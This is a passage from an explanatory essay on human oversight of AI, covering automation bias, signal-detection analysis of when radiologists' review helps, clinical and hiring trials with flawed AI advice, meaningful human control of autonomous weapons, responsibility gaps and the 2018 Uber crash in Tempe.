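We also learn little about responsibility from experiments. A volunteer who accepts a wrong answer loses a few points, while a radiologist may have to explain a missed bleed to a patient's family. If the law or the hospital's rules require a person to answer for each diagnosis, the hospital can't use the tool alone. The relevant comparison is then between the radiologist with the tool and without it, and on average people do better with the tool. If the hospital could lawfully and responsibly use the tool alone, it would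 have reason to test whether the radiologist's review helps, because on average people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone.

Accuracy may also be the wrong measure. Suppose that in the 100 decisions above, the 5 scans that only the radiologist reads correctly are bleeds the tool missed, and the 15 that only the tool reads correctly are false alarms she would have raised. Working with the tool, she catches 4 of the 5 bleeds but wrongly overrules it on 8 of the 15 healthy patients. The pair gets 86 decisions right, and the tool alone gets 90. If a missed bleed does as much harm as ten false alarms, the tool's 5 missed bleeds count as 50, while the pair's 1 missed bleed and 8 false alarms count as 18. The 5 scans that both misread add the same harm either way, so the pair is much safer than the tool alone, though less accurate.

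## Can people catch an AI system's mistakes?

In the example of 100 scans, the radiologist caught four of the five bleeds the tool missed. A hospital that relies on her as a safeguard needs her to keep catching misses on every shift, even though the tool is nearly always right. Long before modern AI, psychologists doubted that people could do this.

### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied the operators of industrial plants, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that engineers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, but leave people with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

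An operator who rarely runs the plant by hand gets out of practice. But when she has to take over, something unusual has probably gone wrong, so she needs more skill, and therefore more training, than she did before automation. She also has to check a computer that her employer installed because it makes decisions better than she does. If it works faster than she can, or uses more information, she can't repeat its calculations and can only judge whether the result looks plausible. Shukla and colleagues add that reliable automation can hide an operator's weaknesses, because nobody sees how she performs without it.

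Watching for rare events is hard in itself. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who was studying radar operators, asked volunteers to watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and to report an occasional double step. Within about half an hour, they were missing more of the double steps. A radiologist has more to do than Mackworth's volunteers, but a good tool's errors are also rare, and people are more likely to miss things that are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered pictures for an object missed it 7% of the time when it was in half the pictures, and 30% when it was in only one in a hundred.

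An operator who only watches may also lose situation awareness, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines as perceiving and understanding the relevant facts about what is going on. Shukla and colleagues mention a flight crew who relied on automated settings and didn't notice that their plane had drifted 70 miles off course. A radiologist who opens only the scans that a tool flags might similarly not notice that a scanner has started producing blurred images. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that overseeing automation can weaken the abilities that oversight requires.

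### Automation bias

Automation bias takes two forms. The radiologist makes an error of commission when she acts on wrong advice, for example by reporting a bleed because the tool marked a harmless calcification as blood. She makes an error of omission when the tool marks nothing and she misses a bleed that she would have found alone.

In a simulated flight task in 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people with a computer aid missed events the aid failed to announce, and followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, quotes their explanation that people with an automated cue put less effort into looking for other information and thinking it through. The article also describes an older study of computer-read electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted the computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation,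 an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

Experience helps people somewhat in catching an AI system's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The most experienced radiologists graded 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. These results concern errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong suggestion, but the paper also reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when an AI system missed a cancer. Such omissions may be harder to prevent, because there is no mark for the radiologist to question.

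### When checking reduces errors

An overseer can also do harm by distrusting the AI system too much. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory to weigh an overseer's successes against her mistakes. Researchers first developed the theory to measure how well people pick out a faint signal, such as a radar echo, from background noise. For an overseer, the signal is a wrong output.

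Her hit rate, *H*, is the share of wrong outputs that she corrects. Her false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of right outputs that she changes. If *e* is the tool's error rate, she corrects a share *H* × *e* of all cases and spoils a share *F* × (1 − *e*). When the answer is yes or no and all errors are equally bad, oversight therefore reduces errors only if

*H* × *e* > *F* × (1 − *e*).

Suppose the tool has labelled 10,000 scans "no bleed" and 1% of those labels are wrong. The radiologist checks them all, with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%:

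| | Label wrong (100 scans) | Label right (9,900 scans) |
|---|---|---|
| **She changes it** | 60 | 495 |
| **She leaves it** | 40 | 9,405 |

She leaves 40 of the tool's errors in place and adds 495 of her own, so the total rises from 100 to 535. She adds more errors than she removes because her 5% false-alarm rate applies to the 9,900 scans the tool got right, while her 60% hit rate applies to only the 100 it got wrong. If she lowered her false-alarm rate to 0.5% and still caught 60% of the errors, she would add only about 50, and the total would fall to about 90. At a false-alarm rate of about 0.6%, she would add as many errors as she removed.

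The same radiologist would be useful with a worse tool. If 10% of the labels were wrong, she would correct 600 of them and change 450 correct labels to wrong ones, reducing the total from 1,000 errors to 850. So when a hospital buys a more accurate tool, her review can start adding errors overall instead of removing them, even if she works as well as before.

A radiologist can't solve the problem just by intervening less often. Signal detection theory distinguishes her sensitivity, meaning how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from her threshold for acting on a suspicion. If she raises the threshold, she makes fewer false alarms but also catches fewer errors. Suppose she starts with a 60% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate, and her impressions of right and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, as the standard version of the theory assumes. If she then becomes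 cautious enough to cut her false alarm rate to 0.5%, she will catch only about 25% of the tool's errors. Total errors would be about 125, still worse than the tool alone, and even the best possible threshold would reduce them only to about 97. To get down to 90, she needs to become better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, perhaps with sharper images or more knowledge of the patient.

But equal costs are unrealistic here, because the tool's errors are missed bleeds and hers are false alarms. If a missed bleed does *k* times as much harm as a false alarm, oversight helps when

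*k* × *H* × *e* > *F* × (1 − *e*).

With the original rates of 60% and 5%, *k* must be greater than 8.25. Suppose it is 10, as in the example of 100 scans, so that a missed bleed causes 10 units of harm and a false alarm causes one. The tool's 100 missed bleeds then cause 1,000 units. With the radiologist, the 40 remaining missed bleeds cause 400 units and the 495 false alarms cause 495, for a total of 895. Her review makes patients safer even though it raises the number of errors from 100 to 535.

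The conclusion changes again if the tool has labelled the 10,000 scans "bleed". At the same rates, she would correct 60 false alarms but dismiss 495 real bleeds, raising the harm from 100 units to 4,990. A hospital may therefore have good reason to let her overrule a "no bleed" label more freely than a "bleed" label.

### Doctors and planted errors

Researchers can measure how often overseers catch mistakes by planting some. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a now-outdated model. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into three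 of the six recommendations.

Physicians offered ChatGPT advice with planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those offered error-free advice. They put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases in which both had good advice, the errors must have lowered the rate of correct first diagnoses by about 29 percentage points on the other three. The effect on physicians who read the bad advice was probably larger, because only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

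The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from missing good advice rather than believing bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that included a baseline. Correct advice made accurate decisions much more likely, and wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline. The article also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

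Less experienced people may have the most to gain from AI and also be the least able to catch its mistakes. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study, found that suggestions from language models helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but didn't help specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. This time everyone received flawed advice in three of the six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, which the researchers derived from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than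 the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). No group received only error-free advice, so we can't tell how much of the harm from the flawed advice this information prevented.

Half of the cases in each trial contained planted errors. A physician who spots one mistake in such a trial has good reason to look for more, while in a hospital she may go for days without seeing one. She could therefore catch a smaller share of errors at work than in the trials. But a real patient may make her more careful than a written case does.

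### Biased advice in hiring and lending

Unfair decisions can be harder to recognise than wrong diagnoses. If an AI system recommends a man over a woman for one job, he may simply be the better candidate. Bias becomes clear only over many decisions, and an overseer usually sees one at a time. Overseers can miss a system's general weaknesses for the same reason. Sánchez describes an older model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals were already using the model, but routine use hadn't revealed how weak it was. In an independent test, it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

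Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would correct for bias in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). They recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well or repaid a lot.

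Some of the professionals decided alone. Others got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers told those with an AI which kind it was, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite this warning, the professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. People who decided alone had favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians.

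Yet when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the behavior to algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals overruled the AI often but not selectively, so they rejected much of its good advice and still adopted some of its bias. In signal detection terms, they had low sensitivity, and a different threshold for overruling the AI wouldn't have helped much.

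The 2023 experiment used simple predictive models and rewarded people for choosing high performers, not for being fair. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants tended to see themselves as representing their employer and didn't want to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI. A company that told overseers to look for discrimination, and rewarded them for finding it, might get better results.

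People seem to have deferred more to AI advice in a University of Washington experiment described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with suggestions from a simulated AI system. Some of the suggestions were racially biased, and participants' choices mirrored the bias. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so their applications gave participants no reason to reject the advice.

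An earlier experiment, published by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in 2019, found similar problems when online workers predicted how risky it would be to release defendants before trial. Even with a risk score to help them, the workers predicted less accurately than the score alone. Seeing the score also tended to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants. The workers weren't judges, but Gaube and colleagues cite the study as evidence that oversight can itself introduce errors and bias.

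### When overseers succeed

Human operators do sometimes catch automated systems' errors, as *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes. One example comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to display some incorrect scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that the staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

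*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a newer example, a randomised trial in which general cardiologists assessed patients with or without help from AMIE, a medical language model from Google. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, or made-up content, in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. One response included a feature of a heart scan that wasn't in the scan's written findings. The cardiologists caught most of the hallucinations, and those who worked with AMIE made fewer errors overall. But the cardiologists described many of the hallucinations as mild, and their count would leave out any they failed to notice.

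The hotline staff could compare the machine's output with the caller's account and the family's records, and the cardiologists could compare it with the patient's test results. But the professionals in the hiring and lending experiment saw only the same few facts that the AI had used, so it's less surprising that they couldn't tell good advice from bad.

Overseers can also work well with AI on a large scale. Sánchez summarises MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or in the standard way, by two radiologists. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their workload fell by 44%. They correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. The trial didn't test the AI alone, so we can't tell how many of its errors the radiologists caught, but any automation bias wasn't strong enough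 to cancel the benefit.

### Do overseers lose their skill?

Bainbridge would have expected the result of the 2025 Polish colonoscopy study, in which endoscopists working without AI found fewer precancerous growths after their clinics had introduced it. Sánchez reports that the detection rate fell from 28.4% in 795 examinations before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in 648 examinations afterwards.

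A gap of 6 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance with this many examinations, but something other than deskilling could have caused it. The study was observational and compared one period with another, so anything else that changed at the same time could have affected the result. Critics have pointed out, for example, that the clinics carried out many more colonoscopies after the AI arrived, and busy endoscopists may be less thorough. Researchers could have ruled out many such explanations by also following, over the same months, similar endoscopists who never used AI. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a reason for further research, not as proof that AI causes deskilling.

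Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for the same effect in Norway and didn't find it. The study followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

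| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced endoscopists** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Experienced endoscopists** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically clear result was that inexperienced endoscopists improved while using AI. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, the inexperienced group's results were almost the same after using AI as before.

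This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish study. The results for experienced endoscopists are compatible with anything from a small improvement to a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The AI also didn't help them detect more polyps, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Pedersen and colleagues counted only polyps of 5 millimetres or more. In an earlier trial that Sánchez describes, much of the benefit from AI came from smaller growths, so endoscopists could have become worse at spotting those without any change in the Norwegian figures. The Norwegian trial also has the same basic weakness as the Polish study, because everyone went through the phases in the same order and nobody worked without AI throughout.

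Neither study measured whether endoscopists became worse at catching the AI's mistakes. A doctor could become somewhat slower at finding polyps unaided and still recognise a wrong marker. She could also remain good at finding polyps unaided but stop looking carefully whenever the AI is on.

Trainees may never acquire the skills that their older colleagues could lose. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a task with AI may not develop the expertise they need to oversee it. There is some evidence to the contrary in colonoscopy. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better on their own than those who had trained conventionally. But the study covered only six endoscopists and used existing records instead of assigning trainees to one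 method or the other, so the better results could reflect who happened to train with AI.

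## What makes human control meaningful, and who answers for harm?

If a radiologist signs an AI-drafted report that misses a bleed, the patient's family will probably want her to answer for it. That seems fair if she had time to study the scan, but less so if the hospital gave her thirty seconds and the draft gave her no reason to look more closely. Philosophers and lawyers use the term "meaningful human control", which comes from a debate about weapons, for control good enough to make it fair to hold people responsible for what a system does.

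### Autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as systems that select and attack targets based on sensor data, not human input. A soldier might launch a drone over a stretch of road without knowing which vehicle it will hit or when. The British organisation Article 36, which campaigns on weapons law, began calling in 2013 for meaningful human control over individual attacks.

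*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) lists three worries behind the demand for such control. Critics doubted that robots could make the distinctions the law of war requires, such as telling civilians from combatants. Some thought it wrong in principle for a machine to decide who lives and dies. Others feared that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an unlawful killing. Better technology might remove the first worry, but it wouldn't necessarily help with the other two.

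The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude token involvement. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) supports extending the description of autonomous weapons to those that need only nominal human input after activation. Under that description, a state couldn't escape the rules by having an operator press "confirm" before every strike.

The United States prefers a different formula. A Department of Defense directive from 2012, updated in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment well before an attack, by studying the area, limiting where and for how long the weapon may operate, and then launching it, but she may have no control over it after that. The word "appropriate" also allows the level of judgment to vary. This flexibility makes sense for a ship's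 defences against incoming missiles, which may have to fire before anyone could approve each shot, but it makes it hard to say what would violate the standard.

### The UN talks in 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons. Negotiators combined judgement and control in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked delegates whether this wording would allow people to exercise control indirectly, for instance before a weapon selects its target.

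The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the group agreed that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But Russia, the United States and some other countries insisted on changes, and the final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Without these properties, it is hard to check whether anyone has control. A United Nations transcript records Turkey's view that the report doesn't require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

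When the treaty's members met in November 2026, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wanted them to ban weapons that people can't adequately understand, predict or control, according to Edwards (2026) in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. They agreed only to spend two more years working on an international instrument. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group may recommend making the instrument binding, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), any country can block an agreement because the members decide by consensus. A month before the meeting, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN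 sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

### Why presence isn't enough

Diplomats can agree on the phrase "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it means, but engineers need a definition precise enough to design for. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to write one.

They argue that a person can be in the loop without being in control. She may have too little information or too few options, like an operator who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. Or she may be able to influence only the less important parts of the process, as when an operator can turn a drone's camera but can't call off its attack.

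Causing the outcome isn't enough to make someone responsible either. A person may launch a weapon deliberately but misunderstand what it can do, or be unable to respond properly in the circumstances. The law sometimes makes people pay for damage they merely caused, but criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. So a government that simply named a person to take the blame could treat her unfairly and still fail to convict her.

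To explain what is missing, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned to a theory of moral responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Fischer and Ravizza argue that people can be responsible for an action even if earlier causes fully explain it, provided they have "guidance control" over it. This requires two things of the process that leads to the action:

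1. It responds to reasons. In a broad enough range of situations, the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. Someone whose phobia keeps her indoors while a neighbour needs help may see the reason but be unable to act on it.
2. It is the person's own. She understands that her choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for them. A brainwashed person fails this condition, but someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin meets it, because she chose to rely on the coin.

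Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of processes inside one person's mind, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to processes that include machines. When a commander sends out an autonomous drone, the process that leads to the attack includes her reasoning and the drone's sensors and software. The two conditions on a person then become conditions on the whole system of people and machines, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call these conditions tracking and tracing.

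### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour demonstrably responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that to know something, a person must have a belief that would change if the facts did. Suppose a commander relies on a drone to find out whether there are children near a target. Tracking requires that:

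- if there were children, the drone would detect them;
- if there were none, it would not report any;
- if the answer changed her reasons for attacking, the drone would change what it did.

These conditions cover what would happen in other situations because a system can get the right results for the wrong reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A head-scan tool could make a similar mistake if it learned to recognise images from a portable scanner that the hospital used mainly for emergencies. Its scores would look good until the hospital started using that scanner for routine patients.

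No system responds correctly every time, so someone has to decide how reliable it must be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think the answer depends on the setting, and that a robot in healthcare should respond better to signs of distress than one in a shop. Designers can also change the system's surroundings. If a self-driving car can't deal safely with cyclists, a city could give such cars separate lanes.

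A system can track human reasons and still do terrible things. A commander might know that her weapon can't distinguish civilians from soldiers and use it anyway to gain an advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the weapon as under meaningful human control, because it carries out her plan. She has committed a crime and is clearly responsible for it.

### Tracing

A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he hits someone, but we still blame him because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. His responsibility traces back to that choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same reasoning to systems that many people design and use. The tracing condition requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who is in a position to understand both

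- what the system can do and what effects it might have, and
- that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

The same person must meet both requirements. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that the commander is responsible for its use. The commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do because of a lack of training. Nobody meets both requirements, so the weapon isn't under meaningful human control, even though no one meant any harm.

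It can be hard for one person to meet both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. She would have to consider, among other things, whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether her staff could switch it off immediately. Even if an official procedure requires her to consider all this, she may not be able to.

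Tracing also places duties on people before anything goes wrong. Pilots normally defer to the systems that steer an airliner away from a collision, because there are only seconds to react. They should therefore find out in advance whether the cockpit will let them do what they ought to in an emergency. If the designers made this impossible to check, responsibility for an accident may trace back to the designers instead.

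### Whose reasons count?

A self-driving car can respond to reasons at several levels. In 2020 Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio gave the example of a car steering right because its driver wants to leave the motorway, because she wants to get home, because she wants to be rested for work tomorrow, because she wants to do well in her career. They call reasons near the start of this chain proximal and those near the end distal. Proximal reasons are usually simpler and closer in time to the action.

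A driver's proximal and distal reasons can conflict. Suppose she steers towards the exit without noticing a motorcyclist beside her. A car that turned with the wheel would follow her proximal reason, to take the exit, while one that waited for the motorcyclist to pass would follow her distal reason, to get home safely. Other people's reasons matter too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a self-driving car should follow the traffic rules that society has set, rather than a driver's own interpretation of them. A car can therefore be under human control even when it doesn't do what the person inside it wants.

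The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp points out that the word "reasons" is ambiguous here. If someone takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain, her belief explains what she does, but nothing about the weather counts in favour of taking it. He calls reasons that explain an action motivating and reasons that count in favour of it normative, and he argues that a system should track normative reasons. The theory of guidance control also needs normative reasons, because an addict acts on motivating reasons all the time but cannot respond to the good reasons she has for stopping.

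But if the system should track normative reasons, tracking may not show who is responsible. The motorcyclist's presence is a reason for the car to wait, whether we consider the driver, the engineer or the regulator. If the car doesn't wait, we know it failed to respond to a good reason, but we don't know whose failure that was. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracing alone to decide who is responsible. The commander's unlawful attack supports his view. There was no good reason for the attack, so on his reading her weapon fails the tracking condition, yet she is plainly to blame.

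### Four properties to design for

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, translated tracking and tracing into four properties that a development team can work towards:

1. The team specifies the morally significant situations in which the system may operate, and the AI stays within those limits. Carmakers already specify the roads and weather that an automated car can handle. This property adds what the system ought to do, much as a hammer can injure someone but shouldn't be used for that.
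2. The people and the AI have suitable and compatible representations of the situation.
3. Each person's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control the system.
4. There are explicit links between what the AI does and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

One of their two scenarios is a hiring system that scores recorded interviews by facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice. The developers trained it on interviews with current employees and those employees' performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and nobody gets an explanation of the scores. If a good candidate fails because she was nervous on camera, the employer can't tell, so the system lacks the second property. A recruiter who had to answer for the fairness of the shortlist would also be unable to check whether it was fair, which violates the third property.

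In the other scenario, a car can complete whole trips by itself, and its maker advertises this. The driver may take her hands off the wheel but must stay alert throughout and take over when an alarm sounds. She has full authority over the car, but Mackworth's experiments with the moving pointer suggest that she may not be able to pay attention for that long.

The list is useful for finding faults, but it comes from structured brainstorming among researchers from several disciplines, not from a comparison of systems with and without the four properties. It also leaves each team to decide which moral limits to write down.

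### The radiologist's conditions

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole arrangement, and someone far from the hospital could satisfy the tracing condition. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, looks at the individual overseer instead. They argue that she needs four things to be effective:

- causal power, meaning that she can change what the system does or what follows from it;
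- epistemic access, meaning that she can know enough about the situation, the system and her own options;
- self-control, meaning that she can decide on a course of action and carry it out;
- fitting intentions, meaning that she actually wants to do what the role is for.

Sterz and colleagues regard the first three as the conditions for moral responsibility. The fourth is different because someone can be fully responsible for her work and still do it badly on purpose or care only about clearing the queue.

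The hospital could let the head-scan tool clear normal-looking scans or have the radiologist read every scan first, and the two options have very different results on these tests.

| | Tool first (cleared scans) | Radiologist first |
|---|---|---|
| **Tracking** | The result can't reflect the patient's fall or blood thinners, because the tool doesn't use the history. | The history can affect every report, because she reads it. |
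| **Tracing** | Managers may count on her to catch misses, while she counts on their tests of the tool. | She understands her own finding and knows she must answer for it. |
| **Causal power** | She can stop a report, but only for ten minutes. | She decides what every report says. |
| **Epistemic access** | She has a draft and a low score unless she opens the scan. | She has the images, the history and then a second opinion. |
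| **Self-control** | With about 30 seconds a scan, she can hardly make a considered decision. | She has about four minutes a scan, though she may still be tired. |
| **Fitting intentions** | Targets for speed may tempt her to let drafts go. | The same targets may tempt her to ignore disagreements. |

If the tool clears a scan that shows a bleed and she doesn't stop the report in time, it would be unfair to put most of the blame on her. The managers chose the arrangement and could have worked out how little time it left her. Never having done this calculation doesn't excuse them, because tracing depends on whether someone was *in a position* to understand the risks.

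If she reads the scan first and misses the bleed, she meets the conditions for responsibility, but she isn't necessarily to blame. Some bleeds are so faint that a careful radiologist would miss them, and having control over a decision doesn't mean every mistake is negligent.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold a manufacturer or operator responsible because they can know what a machine will do and control it. But if the machine keeps changing its behaviour as it learns, they may be unable to predict that behaviour, even in principle. Matthias thought it would then be unfair to blame them.

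In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied this worry to war. Suppose an autonomous weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could make its own choices, and the commander couldn't predict them. Blaming the machine seems pointless because we can't punish it in any way that matters to it. Sparrow argued that a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, and concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

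Other philosophers deny that there is a gap, or that it matters. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think the important question about autonomous weapons is whether they distribute risk fairly, not whether someone is to blame for each death. Daniel Tigard argues that holding someone responsible can take several forms, so people may still have to answer for a harm even when blame would be inappropriate. Sven Nyholm suggests treating people as the supervisors of machines that act on their behalf, which would make whoever directs the joint work responsible.

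A similar dispute is under way at the UN. ThePrint reports that some delegates want new rules to close gaps in accountability, while the existing law of war already places duties on states and individuals, not on machines.

The deniers have a good reply to Matthias in many cases, because releasing a machine that nobody can predict is itself a choice, and a company that makes it knowingly can't plead surprise. The reply is weaker when the developers tested carefully and no reasonable person would have foreseen that kind of harm. We might then accept that nobody is to blame, as with some natural disasters, and still make sure that someone compensates the victims. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin have suggested a compulsory tax or insurance for everyone who uses self-driving cars. Lawmakers could also make deployers answer for whatever their AI agents do, whether or not the deployers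 were careless.

In other cases, someone is responsible but nobody can find out who. When hundreds of people have worked on a system, each may have made a small decision that contributed to the harm. More records would help with this problem, but not with Matthias's, because in his nobody had control. This is one reason the loss of the word "traceability" from the UN report matters.

### The moral crumple zone

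People who look for someone to blame may also settle on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and a confused crew suddenly had to fly by hand. Much of the public discussion afterwards was about the pilots' mistakes, and less of it was about how automation had shaped their skills and situation.

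A responsibility gap leaves nobody to blame, while a moral crumple zone puts more blame on one person than their control justifies. A hospital could create a moral crumple zone to avoid the appearance of a responsibility gap, by having a radiologist sign reports she has no time to check.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

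The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it switched, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was likely, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, to avoid braking for false alarms. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 3.5 metres from her. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for whenever its own software was driving.

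Vasquez had been looking down at her phone for much of the trip, and police concluded that she was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including weak supervision of operators and too little protection against the complacency that automation encourages. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Managers could have checked recordings of the operators but rarely did.

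Uber soon reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. A judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

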